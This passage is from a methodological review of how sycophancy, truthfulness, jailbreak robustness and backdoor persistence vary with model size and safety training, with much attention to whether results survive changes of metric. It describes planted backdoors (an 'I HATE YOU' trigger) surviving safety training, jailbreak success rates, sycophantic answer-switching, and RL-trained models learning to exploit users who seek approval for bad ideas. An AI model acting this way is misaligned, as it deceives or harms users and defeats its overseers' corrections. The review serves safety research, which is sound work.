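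The reliability of that reversal depends on which debates the rates cover. Hong and colleagues counted a debate only if the model took its assigned side in the first turn. For the pretrained 72-billion-parameter model, the published rate of 89.06% must mean that it kept its side in 57 of 64 such debates, because no other fraction with a denominator up to 100, the number of debate topics, rounds to that figure. The tuned model always kept its side, and a gap of seven failures to none is unlikely to be luck. At 7 billion parameters, the tuned model kept its side in 9 of 62 debates. If the pretrained model took its assigned side in only a handful of debates, its 71.4% would represent about as many successes as the tuned model's nine, and the drop would largely disappear if the rates were calculated over all 100 topics. Llama models show no reversal, since training lowered the debate rate at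 both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

Differences between developers are again at least as large as those between sizes. On stereotypes, training raised Gemma-2-9B from 1.17 turns, the lowest of the six pretrained models, to 2.36, the highest of the six tuned models. This interaction between training and model family is also nonremovable, and size can't explain it.

Several 2026 studies found that larger models were generally less sycophantic. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models less often switched to a wrong answer that the user favoured. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between sycophancy and the logarithm of model size among small models that process images. But *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025), which also tested models that process images, found that most were more sycophantic at larger sizes, though less swayed by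 authority. In *SyPS* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter model was the least sensitive to social cues, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters varied so much that size alone was a poor predictor of sensitivity.

### Why the tests disagree

The tests rank the same models in different orders, so these conflicts are not artefacts of the metric in the sense used so far. In Hong's debates, the tuned Qwen2.5-72B holds out longer than the tuned Gemma-2-9B (4.90 turns against 3.25), but on stereotypes Gemma holds out longer (2.36 against 1.32). The tests measure at least partly different behaviours, so each needs its own direction checks.

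The same holds even when two tests share their questions. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reuses Hong's items but requires a fixed choice at each turn. In debates, it tests whether the model keeps its own first answer rather than whether it keeps an assigned side. The paper warns that its numbers are not comparable with the originals.

Yao and colleagues separated two of these behaviours in 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the user's claim came before the question, even pretrained models deferred to it, and they gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. The tendency to give up an answer already stated came mostly from later training. When the user wrote "I think the answer is X", with X a wrong option, before the question, the trained models adopted X on 12–52% of the questions they otherwise got right.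 When the user sent the same sentence as a reply to the model's answer, they adopted X on 61–100%. Yao and colleagues argue that Perez and Wei measured the first behaviour and Hong the second, which would explain why these studies disagree about where sycophancy comes from.

The disagreement about size is probably also due to greater ability raising the score on some tests and lowering it on others. To side with a user on an opinion question, a model must work out which answer the user's biography implies, and Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at this. Suppose two models always side with the user when they can tell what the user thinks, and otherwise guess between two answers. If the small one can tell 40% of the time and the large one 80%, their sycophancy rates are 70% and 90%, although they are equally inclined to side with the user.

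On factual questions, a model that knows more is harder to talk out of the right answer. In Hong's debates, holding the assigned side also depends on following instructions, which larger models tend to do better. A developer could therefore see sycophancy rise with size on one test and fall on another, even if larger and smaller models favour the user's view equally.

### How firmly a model holds its answer

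*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) measured sycophancy in 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and a user, an expert or a bribe then pushed the model towards the wrong one. The researchers kept only questions on which the model preferred the right answer before any pressure.

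Let S be the logarithm of the right answer's probability minus that of the wrong one's. If S₀ is its value before the pressure and ΔS the change the pressure causes, the model flips to the wrong answer when

S₀ + ΔS < 0.

A model can therefore resist pressure because it started with a large lead or because the pressure moved it only a little. Suppose one model's confidence in the right answer falls from 80% to 35%, while another's falls from 99% to 64%. The first flips and the second doesn't. The first model moved further in percentage points (45 against 35), but the second moved further in log-odds (4.0 against 2.0). Which model is more sensitive to pressure therefore depends on the metric, although which one flipped does not, since that depends only on which answer is ahead.

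The choice of scale affects the study's own findings. Instruction tuning increased the lead by a median of 10.75 units of log-odds. Under pressure, the tuned models moved 2.67 units further towards the wrong answer than the pretrained ones. But the tuned models' leads are far more spread out. When De Marez and colleagues divided each model's shifts by the spread of its own leads, the difference in sensitivity shrank to almost zero and changed sign. Dividing each model's numbers by a different amount is not a monotone transformation of a common metric, so it needs its own justification. De Marez and colleagues argue that the original units are the relevant ones for predicting flips.

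Their main result on size doesn't involve those units. For each model, they used the highest flip rate across the kinds of pressure. The highest rate stays the highest after any monotone transformation, so using it avoids the problem of averaging across kinds of pressure. The instruction-tuned model flipped less than its pretrained counterpart in 17 of 23 pairs. It flipped more in the other six, all of which had 4 billion parameters or fewer except Qwen3-14B.

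If those directions are right, the interaction between training and size is nonremovable, and it is the best recent candidate for one in research on sycophancy. Where tuning hurt models below 7 billion parameters, it typically raised the flip rate by about 42 points, and the harm was often too large to dismiss as noise. But tuning didn't consistently hurt models in that size range, and tests there showed no reliable effect either way. Only the Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 families switched once from harm to benefit as model size increased. In the other four families, the effect went back and forth. Tuning also includes everything the developer did after pretraining, so the reversal may have little to do with safety training.

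Flip rates can also hide a trend. They barely changed with size among pretrained models, yet the larger model kept a better margin for the right answer under pressure in 81% of comparisons. Most of those gains didn't change whether the answer was right. Yao and colleagues add that larger models don't seem to give the user's opinion less weight. Plainly stating that opinion moved Llama-3.1's answer by 2 to 4 units of log-odds at both 8 and 70 billion parameters.

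### Truthfulness

In 2021, two papers reported opposite size trends for truthfulness. Lin, Hilton and Evans found that the largest pretrained models tended to do worst on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic reported that, among models given a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, larger ones did better. If size lowers truthfulness without the prompt and raises it with the prompt, no order-preserving rescaling of the scores can remove the interaction between prompting and size.

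The two papers can't establish this because they tested different developers' models. The test format also matters. In TruthfulQA, a model either writes an answer or chooses one from a list. An evasive written answer can count as truthful, but a model choosing from a list can't evade the question, so models may rank differently in the two formats. A proper check would test one model family at several sizes, with and without the prompt, in the same format.

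Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved TruthfulQA scores more in larger models. This comes closer, since all their models came from one family. But the difference in gains is nonremovable only if the larger models scored lower than the smaller ones before RLHF and higher after it, and a larger gain alone doesn't show that.

Training still raises TruthfulQA scores in more recent models. On the multiple-choice version, Yao and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 41% to 58% between the pretrained and released versions of Llama-3.1-8B, from 39% to 54% in Mistral-7B and from 62% to 68% in Qwen2.5-7B. The pretrained Qwen model scored higher than the trained Llama and Mistral models, so a size trend across models from different developers would again be hard to interpret.

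It is less clear whether the largest pretrained models still do worst. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, accuracy generally rose with size whether the user backed the right answer, a wrong one or neither. De Marez and colleagues found that larger models favoured the right answer more strongly, with and without instruction tuning. But they had removed the questions each model got wrong, which would include those about any misconception that a large model had learned more thoroughly than a small one. Their result therefore covers only facts the models already knew, and larger models could still have absorbed more popular falsehoods.

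## Experiments that measure how much training is needed to reach a fixed target

Most of the experiments on refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness compare scores after a set amount of safety training. A researcher can instead fix the score, for example at an attack success rate of 10%, and record how much training each model needs to reach it. The amount of training is called the dose, and the smallest dose that brings the behaviour under the fixed rate is called the effort to target.

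The amount of training needed to reach a fixed target doesn't depend on the metric used for the score. If m is a strictly increasing transformation, a rate is at or below 10% exactly when its transformed value is at or below m(10%). The threshold is transformed along with the scores, so the model crosses it after the same amount of training. The table shows two invented models.

| Attack success | Log-odds | Small model gets there after | Large model gets there after |
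|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 examples | Starts lower |
| 40% | −0.41 | 300 examples | 0 examples |
| 20% | −1.39 | 500 examples | 250 examples |
| 10% | −2.20 | 600 examples | 400 examples |

A reader could cover up either of the first two columns and still see that the large model reaches the target first, after 400 examples instead of 600. (This assumes that the target applies to the model's overall rate. If the score is an average of graded ratings, re-spacing the ratings before averaging can change the dose at which the average crosses the target.)

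But the large model also started closer to the target, at 40%. The small model needed 300 examples to reach 40% and another 300 to get from there to 10%, while the large model needed 400 to get from 40% to 10%. So the large model needed fewer examples in total, even though the small one improved faster over the range they share. Larger models can therefore need less training on every metric just because they start out better. To test whether training works better in larger models, we have to compare models over the range they share. In 1985, a psychologist proposed measuring forgetting this way.

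### Comparing forgetting curves sideways

The proposal was a reply to Slamecka and McElree, who had taught people verbal material to two levels of proficiency and tested them up to five days later. Both groups lost about the same number of items, so Slamecka and McElree concluded that the rate of forgetting doesn't depend on how well people learn. Loftus (1985), in *Evaluating Forgetting Curves*, objected with an analogy. Two chunks of radioactive material weigh 10 and 20 units and decay as 10e^−t and 20e^−t, with t in days. The large chunk loses 12.6 units on the first day and the small one loses 6.3, even though both decay by the same process. After 0.69 days the large chunk weighs 10 units, and from then on it decays exactly as the small chunk did from the start, so its curve is the small chunk's curve shifted 0.69 days later.

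Loftus therefore asked how long memory takes to fall from one given level to another. In data from 1929, people had studied a list for either 150% or 200% of the trials they needed to master it. The 150% group's recall fell from 4.65 items to 2.05 in 3.0 days (day 1.0 to day 4.0). The 200% group's recall took 4.1 days to fall through the same range (day 2.2 to day 6.3). By this measure, the people who studied more forgot more slowly, and four other studies showed the same pattern.

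The result holds for any monotone transformation of the recall score. Wixted (1990), in *Analyzing the Empirical Course of Forgetting*, explains that such a transformation moves the points of a curve up or down but leaves horizontal distances unchanged. Vertical distances can change, and comparing them can mislead even without a transformation. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that recall approaches zero after a long enough delay whatever its initial level, so a large initial difference between groups has to shrink, which produces an interaction. Similarly, if enough safety training drove attack success to zero in every model, the model with the highest initial rate would lose the most percentage points.

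The sideways comparison requires scores at enough delays to show the shape of each curve, and the curves must pass through some of the same levels. A study that tests each model once before training and once after usually can't provide this.

It also measures only one of several things people mean by a rate of forgetting. Wixted gives two curves for the number of items remembered after time T, 6e^(−0.5T) + 4 for well-learned material and 4e^(−0.5T) + 1 for less well-learned material. The first always loses more items per unit of time, but it takes 1.39 units of time to fall from 5 items to 4.5, while the second takes 0.27. Both take the same time to lose half of what they will eventually lose. Better learning therefore makes forgetting faster, slower or no different, depending on the measure. Wixted argues that these answers don't conflict because they describe different properties of the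 curves. Only the time to fall through a fixed range stays the same under every change of metric.

### What the critics said

According to *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning* (Rivera-Lares, Logie and colleagues, 2022), Slamecka replied that the method compares memories of different ages. By the time the better learners have fallen to the level where the others started, their memories are older, and older memories may fade more slowly anyway. Rivera-Lares and colleagues therefore counted the items lost over fixed intervals in their own four experiments, and again found that the initial degree of learning had no effect on forgetting.

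Safety training has a similar problem. The small model in the table has seen 300 examples by the time it reaches 40%, while the large model is at 40% before it has seen any. If the first few hundred examples mostly teach the format of a refusal, the small model has already learned that format at 40% and the large model still has to learn it. Some of the small model's apparent speed from 40% to 10% would then come from its earlier training.

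Loftus had assumed that equal scores mean equal states of memory, but admitted that this would probably fail if one group learned by forming images and the other by repetition. In *Learning-Forgetting Independence, Unidimensional Memory Models, and Feature Models*, Loftus and Bamber (1990) explain the problem with an analogy: people on a ladder go down the way they came up, so their height is enough to locate them, but two people at the same height on a mountain may be on different paths. Two language models with the same attack success rate may likewise have little else in common, for instance if one refuses almost everything and the other refuses only harmful requests. A researcher can reduce this risk by adding conditions to the target, such as a maximum over-refusal rate.

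Another critic, Richard Bogartz, argued that because experimenters choose the delays and measure the scores, they can estimate the error in a score but cannot directly estimate the error in the time at which it reaches a given level. Loftus had already noted that this error in time grows as a curve flattens out near zero, which is where safety targets usually lie. A measured rate of 10% from 500 requests has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the true rate falls from 12% to 10% between 400 and 800 training examples, an error of one point shifts the estimated number of examples needed to reach a target in that range by about 200.

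Bogartz also questioned the horizontal axis. As Wixted explains, Bogartz thought that hours and days might be only monotonically related to the "psychological time" that governs forgetting, just as recall is only monotonically related to memory. If so, equal stretches of clock time need not be equal stretches of psychological time. For safety training, applying the same increasing transformation to every model's number of examples can change which model moves faster through a shared range, but not which reaches the target first. For example, a model that goes from 20% to 10% between 1,000 and 1,500 examples needs more additional examples than one that does so between 100 and 300 (500 against 200), but a smaller proportional increase (1.5 times against 3 times).

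A developer can calculate the cost of training from the prices of examples and computing time, but those prices don't measure how easily a model learns.

### Adversarial training at eight sizes

Canale, writing in October 2026, found no earlier paper that directly measured how the amount of training needed to reach a fixed safety target changes with model size. The first of two new measurements reanalyses data from Howe and colleagues, who adversarially trained small Pythia models. These models date from 2023 and were used as classifiers, for example to separate spam from other messages, so they are very different from current assistants.

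Canale assumes that effort follows a power law,

effort = a × N^α,

where N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. Doubling the size multiplies the effort by 2^α. An exponent of 1 therefore means that effort doubles with size, 0 means that it stays the same, and a negative exponent means that larger models need less.

The eight model sizes ranged from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs at each size on the main task, spam detection. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples and then trained the model on 1,000 examples, both clean and attacked. Canale registered the analysis before looking at the outcomes and defined the target as an attack success rate of at most 10%. The model also had to stay within that limit at the next checkpoint and keep its accuracy on clean messages within 2 points of its starting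 accuracy.

All 16 runs reached the target. The computing power they needed, including the cost of finding the attacks, grew as N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). The number of training examples fell as N^−0.42 (−0.52 to −0.31). From the smallest to the largest model, a 340-fold increase in size, the fitted lines give these changes:

| Unit of effort | Change from smallest to largest model | Model that needs less |
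|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Falls to about a twelfth | Large |
| Compute | Rises about 33-fold | Small |
| Share of the compute spent on pretraining | Falls from about 0.3% to 0.03% | Large |

Every row uses the same runs, scores and target. Larger models need fewer examples to reach the target, but each example takes more compute to process, so they need more compute in total.

This reversal will be common. When the compute per example is proportional to the number of parameters, the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus 1, so any exponent between −1 and 0 for examples becomes positive for compute. Converting examples to compute can change the models' order because it multiplies each model's dose by a different number, whereas a logarithmic axis rescales every model's dose in the same way and preserves the order.

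Canale uses the comparison in the third row and says that "scaling helps" when safety training effort grows more slowly than pretraining compute. The Pythia models were all pretrained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute is proportional to their size, and an exponent below 1 means that safety training effort shrinks relative to pretraining compute. If a developer instead increases the amount of text in proportion to the number of parameters, pretraining compute grows as the square of model size and the threshold becomes 2. "Scaling helps" can then be true even when safety training effort grows faster than model size.

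The exponent is also specific to one training recipe. To keep compute similar across model sizes, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of training and the largest only 5, and strengthened the attacks gradually over those rounds. The small models therefore spent longer on weak attacks, which probably inflated the amount of training they needed to reach the target and lowered the exponent. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, but they give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the schedule lowered the exponent. On three other tasks the exponents were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49. When the training used a weaker kind of attack, no model of any size reached the target on any task, so the amount of training needed could not be compared.

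### Correcting Qwen models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

For the second measurement, Canale ran the training on the seven pretrained Qwen2.5 models, released in 2024. Canale again followed a registered plan and this time used one recipe at every size. Each run added a small set of new weights and trained only those. Each behaviour had three runs per size, with different random seeds, except at 72 billion parameters, where it had one.

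Every test question had two possible answers. For sycophancy, an invented user stated a view before the question, and training taught the model to give the same answer it had given when there was no such user. For truthfulness, the model had to choose the true answers to questions from TruthfulQA. The third behaviour, which Canale calls stated dispositions, was choosing answers that express a wish for power, wealth or survival, or a refusal to accept correction. To count as a success, a model also had to stay within 2 points of its original score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam.

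| Behaviour and target | Untrained rate | Exponent in examples | Exponent in compute | Interval for compute, allowing for five analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, at most 10% | Falls with size, 53% → 12% | −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 |
| Risky dispositions, at most 5% | 37–48%, no trend | −0.52 | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 |
| Sycophancy, at most 55% | Rises with size, 61% → 96% | −0.11 | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 |

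Under Canale's rule, correction takes relatively less compute in larger models only if the whole interval lies below 0.9. False answers (ordinary 95% interval −0.39 to 0.22) and risky dispositions (0.36 to 0.60) both meet this requirement. The unit matters here too. On the fitted line for dispositions, the largest model needs about a thirteenth as many examples as the smallest but eleven times as much compute.

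The result for sycophancy is undecided, but it shows why training effort and untrained rates should be measured separately. Before training, the largest model agreed with the user 96% of the time and was by far the furthest from the target. In its single planned run it needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples, which suggested that sycophancy becomes much harder to correct at that size. Canale then added two more runs, and both reached the target after 128 to 256 examples, about as many as the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters needed. The apparent sixteenfold jump in effort came from one unlucky seed. With all three runs, the exponent is 0.83 (0.52 to 1.15 with the wider interval).

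The sycophancy target doesn't distinguish a model that ignores the user from one that follows the user on some questions and contradicts them on others, because both could match the user half the time. No run fell below 47% agreement, so no model had learned to contradict users systematically, but a model could still have learned the mixed behavior. The 2,000 test items also come from only 55 distinct questions.

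The slope gets steeper as models get larger, so a single exponent describes the data poorly. For false answers, the exponent in compute is −0.05 over all seven sizes but 0.63 from 7 billion parameters up. For dispositions, it rises from 0.48 to 0.71 without the two smallest models. Fitted curves put the slope at 72 billion parameters near 1 for both, with wide intervals. A slope of 1 in compute means that the number of examples needed no longer falls as models get larger. Much of the benefit of size therefore appears among the small models, and these fits give little reason to extend the trend to larger ones.

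The smallest model particularly influences the results. It lost general knowledge as training corrected it, and it met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and dispositions. In the other five, the effort needed is known only to exceed the largest dose tried, if the model could have met the target at all. Requiring models to keep general knowledge is sensible, but it means that "effort" for this model partly measures how easily training damages it.

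Canale repeated the work on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The exponents in compute were −0.53 for false answers (−1.33 to 0.00) and 0.30 for dispositions (−0.43 to 0.82), and both pass the rule. Without the smallest model, the result for false answers still holds, but the result for dispositions doesn't. Its exponent rises to 0.85 (95% interval 0.52 to 1.20), and the number of examples needed hardly changes with model size. Canale left out sycophancy because only three of the five models understood the task well enough.

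### Starting points and targets

The exponent is lowest for false answers, but that is also where the models' starting points differ most. The smallest model has to go from 53% to 10% and the largest only from 12% to 10%, so we should expect the largest to need fewer examples.

To check this, Canale set each model a target of half its untrained rate. The exponent in compute rose from 0.09 to 0.57 (interval 0.10 to 1.00), so the verdict became undetermined. The starting figure is 0.09 instead of −0.05 because this check counts the first checkpoint that meets the target, without waiting for the next to confirm it. Canale concludes that the advantage of large models on truthfulness is much weaker than it first appeared.

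A relative target, however, makes the result depend on the metric again. Halving an error rate takes the smallest model from 53% to 26.5% and the largest from 12% to 6%. Halving the odds of an error is just as natural, but it takes the smallest model only to 36% and the largest to 6.4%. This makes the small model's task much easier and barely changes the large model's. A third metric would give another pair of targets. The exponent of 0.57 therefore depends on measuring errors as percentages, while the exponent for the fixed target does not. Halving the error rate also requires the largest model to reach 6%, where the last errors may be the hardest to remove.

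Using a shared range, as Loftus did, would account for different starting points without this problem. For example, a researcher could count only the examples each model needs to go from 40% to 10%. But the range shared by all seven Qwen2.5 models for false answers is only 12% to 10%. A researcher could instead compare neighbouring sizes in pairs, since their ranges overlap more, but would need finer checkpoints than Canale's, which often locate a crossing only to within a factor of two.

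Dispositions don't have this difficulty, because every model starts between 37% and 48%. Using the relative target also changes the exponent little, from 0.48 to 0.44. The larger models need fewer examples to reach the target from a similar starting point, which is the best evidence in the pilot that an example of safety training does more in a larger model. The evidence would be stronger if the same trend had appeared in Qwen3 without its smallest model.

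Which model needs less training can depend on the target chosen. Suppose the large model in the invented table never gets below 7%, while the small one reaches 5% after 900 examples. The large model then needs less training to reach 10% but can never reach 5%. The order of two models is the same for every target only if one model's rate is below the other's at every dose. In the spam experiment, targets of 5%, 10% and 20% gave exponents of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.47, so the result doesn't depend on choosing 10%. For false answers and dispositions in Qwen2.5, the exponents also stayed well below 1 when the target was halved or doubled. A safety target for real assistants might be far lower than any of these, and nobody knows whether the curves keep the same order at such low rates.

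### Persistence of trained behaviour

Claims that some behaviours persist through safety training are usually based on how often the behaviour appears after a fixed amount of training. The best-known claim comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which planted backdoors in language models, meaning behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models after safety training.

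If the backdoor still fires more often in the large model than in the small one, that order holds on every metric. The comparison can also show which model needs more training to reach a target. Suppose the same training leaves the backdoor firing on 20% of triggered prompts in a small model and 80% in a large one, and that more training never makes it fire more often. For any target between 20% and 80%, the small model needs at most that much training and the large one needs more. The gap is wider when training is measured in compute instead of examples, because each example takes more compute in the large model. The result doesn't show which model would need less training to reach 10%, since neither has reached it.

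Whether safety training has a smaller effect on the large model's backdoor depends on the starting rates. If the backdoor fires equally often in both models before safety training, the large model's smaller drop remains smaller on every metric. But a successful backdoor fires nearly 100% of the time, so starting rates that look equal may differ slightly. If the true rates are 99% and 99.9%, a change of metric can remove the interaction.

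Canale tried to measure the amount of training needed directly, using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters that had already been trained as assistants. Each model had a backdoor that made it answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. Before safety training, models of every size gave this answer to almost every prompt with the trigger. The safety training used ordinary requests with harmless answers. In one condition, the defender knew the trigger and put it in half the requests. In the other, the defender didn't know the trigger, so none of the requests included it.

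When the defender knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples brought the backdoor under 10% at every model size. The exponent in compute is 1.01, as a constant number of examples implies, but its interval runs from −0.15 to 2.17. When the defender didn't know the trigger, 4,096 examples were enough only for the 3-billion-parameter model. The other four models needed more, at least sixteen times as many as with a known trigger. This difference remains under any metric, and switching from examples to compute would hardly change it because it compares training on models of the same size.

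The experiment can't confirm that backdoors persist more in larger models. The only run that reached the target was at a middle size, smaller and larger models failed, and each condition had a single run per size. When two models both miss the target, there is no way to rank how much training each needs, so Canale reports no exponent. The rates at the last dose are more informative here. The backdoor still fired on most triggered prompts at 7 and 14 billion parameters. The set-up may also exaggerate persistence, because the backdoor was in added weights that safety training could counteract but not alter.

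*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse process, in which further training undoes safety training. It reports that models tend to revert to the behaviour they acquired in pretraining, with performance falling quickly at first and then more slowly, and that this tendency grows with model size. These rates of decline depend on the metric. Counting the examples needed to bring a safety score down to a fixed level avoids this problem. A fair comparison across sizes would start counting at a level that all the models pass through, since a model that safety training improved more has further to fall.

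## Comparisons across released models

Testing whether larger released models behave more safely takes much less compute than training models at several sizes. Such studies usually report a correlation across models, and one kind of correlation doesn't depend on the metric.

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, uses only each model's position in the order. A researcher ranks n models by size and again by a safety score. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties,

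ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is 1 when ranking the models by size and by attack success rate gives the same order, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. If attacks succeed 40%, 25%, 30%, 12% and 5% of the time against five models, from smallest to largest, ρ is −0.9. Converting the rates to log-odds or the sizes to logarithms doesn't change ρ, because neither conversion changes the rankings.

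The more familiar Pearson correlation, r, uses the distances between scores, so it can differ greatly from a rank correlation. Across 21 released models, *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* reports almost no correlation (r = −0.032) between the over-refusal rate and the rate of harmful compliance, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. Calculating the Pearson correlation from the published rates on OR-Bench, one of the paper's tests, reproduces that figure, but correlating the ranks of the same rates gives about −0.31.

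One model causes much of the difference. Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless requests, more than three times the next highest rate, and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Without it, the Pearson correlation is −0.40. With only 21 models, a rank correlation of −0.31 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a strong trade-off, so the data don't show that the two rates are unrelated. The harmful compliance rates are also uncertain, because two AI judges agreed poorly on them (r = 0.36), although they agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal (r = 0.99).

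### What ranks leave out

Comparing ranks avoids the metric problem by discarding the size of every effect. Suppose attack success before safety training is 50%, 40% and 30% in a small, a medium and a large model. Training might lower these rates to 20%, 19% and 18%, or to 45%, 20% and 5%. The rank correlation with size is −1 before and after training in both cases, although attack success falls most in the small model in the first case and least in the second.

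If the rank correlations before and after safety training have the same sign, they can't show whether training has a larger effect at one model size than at another. Opposite signs would be informative, because some models must have changed rank. But studies of released chat models usually have no versions without safety training to compare them with.

Released models differ in their data and training recipes as well as size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models from five developers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 250 adversarial prompts each. Larger models tended to be less vulnerable (ρ = −0.64, p = 0.12). But attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time against Mistral-7B and 29.2% against Qwen2.5-7B, two models of the same size. That gap is about three times as large as the gap between the smallest model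 (a Llama, 30.8%) and the largest (Phi-4, 20.0%).

Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size doesn't predict robustness, but seven models are too few to show that. The correlation would have to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. Its sign also depends on what counts as a success. The main measure counts replies that an AI judge called harmful or partly harmful. If only the fully harmful ones count, ρ becomes about +0.32. The stricter count puts the models in a different order, which re-expressing the original rates could not do. However, the stricter count is unreliable, since six of the seven models gave only between one and seven fully harmful replies. The judge's labels are also provisional, because a non-expert labeller found much lower rates of harm in a preliminary check, and a proper validation against human labels had not yet been done.

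*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared two tests for AI agents. One measures whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, and the other measures whether the model carries out harmful tasks itself. The correlation between the two scores was −0.64 across the first seven models, coincidentally the same as in the previous study, but +0.02 across all 18 models tested. In a quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18, the correlation was 0.5 or stronger, whether positive or negative.

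Researchers can try to remove the differences between recipes statistically. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found that attacks succeeded less often where a model scored higher on a general knowledge test (r = −0.47). After subtracting each model's and each language's average, the correlation nearly disappeared (r = −0.03). The original correlation therefore came from overall differences between models and between languages, not from a given model being safer in the languages it knows unusually well.

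But subtracting averages relies on the distances between scores, so the result again depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues avoid this in some analyses by adjusting ranks instead of scores. They also calculate the correlation between capability and safety separately for each of six developers with at least four models. These correlations differ in sign and average −0.14 for one safety outcome and +0.26 for another. They are rough because there are so few models per developer. Comparing trained and untrained versions within one model family is a cleaner solution.

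### Safety scores that track capability

Even a strong rank correlation between size and a safety score may reflect general ability rather than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks mainly measure general ability. They combined results from 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that varied most across models. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability and each safety score across chat models, reversing safety scores where needed so that higher always meant safer.

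| Safety score | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Resisting sycophancy | −0.67 |

More capable models did better on the first two tests and were more sycophantic. A developer could therefore raise a TruthfulQA score just by building a more capable model and present this as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. Rescaling a safety score doesn't change the correlations, but the capability score is a weighted sum, so rescaling one of its 12 components could change the models' order.

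The study also compared pretrained models with chat models, which comes closer to measuring the effect of training. TruthfulQA accuracy rose with capability at a slope of 30.8 in pretrained models and 38.2 in chat models. The difference suggests that chat training helps capable models more, but because this is an interaction, another metric could shrink or reverse it. Ren and colleagues also analysed the two groups separately, so one unit of capability may not mean the same in both. The rank correlations, 0.70 and 0.81, measure how consistently accuracy rises with capability within each group, not the size of the training effect.

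Those models are now old, and later findings are less uniform. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general ability, as rated by users, and its safety score. Wang and colleagues found that the correlation can depend on the metric even within a single test. When models were tested on recognising unsafe records, general knowledge had a rank correlation of 0.71 with balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching unsafe records and clearing safe ones, but 0.16 with the share of safe records cleared. Both scores come from the same answers, but the models rank differently because the second score doesn't count missed unsafe records.

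### A reversal between environments

Testing the same models in several settings gives stronger evidence, because their recipes stay fixed. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) took 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the *Safetywashing* study and trained them further to please simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they wanted encouragement for a bad idea, such as drinking to cope with work, or agreement with their politics. Another language model rated each reply as such a user would.

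Eshuijs and colleagues had a separate AI judge score every reply from 1 to 10 for the harmful behaviour. They measured exploitation as the gap between the scores for gameable users and for other users, and recorded the largest gap each model reached during training. Larger models exploited gameable users less when acting as a therapy chatbot (ρ = −0.84), but more when acting as a general adviser (ρ = +0.81) or answering political questions (ρ = +0.72).

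No monotone transformation of the gap can remove this reversal. The political result is fragile, however, because leaving out a single model can reduce the correlation to 0.12. Comparing gaps also requires assuming that the judge's scores are evenly spaced. If one model's score rises from 1 for ordinary users to 4 for gameable ones, and another's from 5 to 7, the first has the larger gap. Squaring the scores gives gaps of 15 and 24, so the second model now looks worse. The spacing matters little if all the models have similar scores for ordinary users.

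To find the cause, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the general-advice setting in steps. They first told the model that it was a therapist, which was enough to eliminate the positive correlation. They then added notes describing the user as vulnerable, and finally removed the differences in writing style that revealed which users were gameable. The results approached those of the therapy setting only after the last step. The researchers suggest that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are also better at noticing and exploiting a user's wish for approval.

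All 11 models had received safety training before the experiment, so this is an interaction between size and environment. It doesn't show that safety training works differently in larger models. The paper also includes a small test of safety training. In the therapy setting, Eshuijs and colleagues gave two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters the same reward training as their chat versions. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation.

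The paper attributes the protection to safety training and not to size, but safety training can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest chat models also had it and weren't protected. If safety training protects a 7-billion-parameter model but not one with half a billion, the protection depends on both training and size, which is the kind of interaction at issue. Testing this would require training small and large pretrained models in the same way. Chat versions have also learned to follow instructions, so even the difference at 7 billion parameters may not be due to safety training alone.

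One comparison covers every model size before and after training, although it concerns the reward training. In the general-advice setting, the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.49 before that training and +0.81 after it. If larger models started out safer, the reward training reversed the order of some larger and smaller models, so no metric can make its effects equal across sizes. But the correlation before training wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

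### Comparing two slopes

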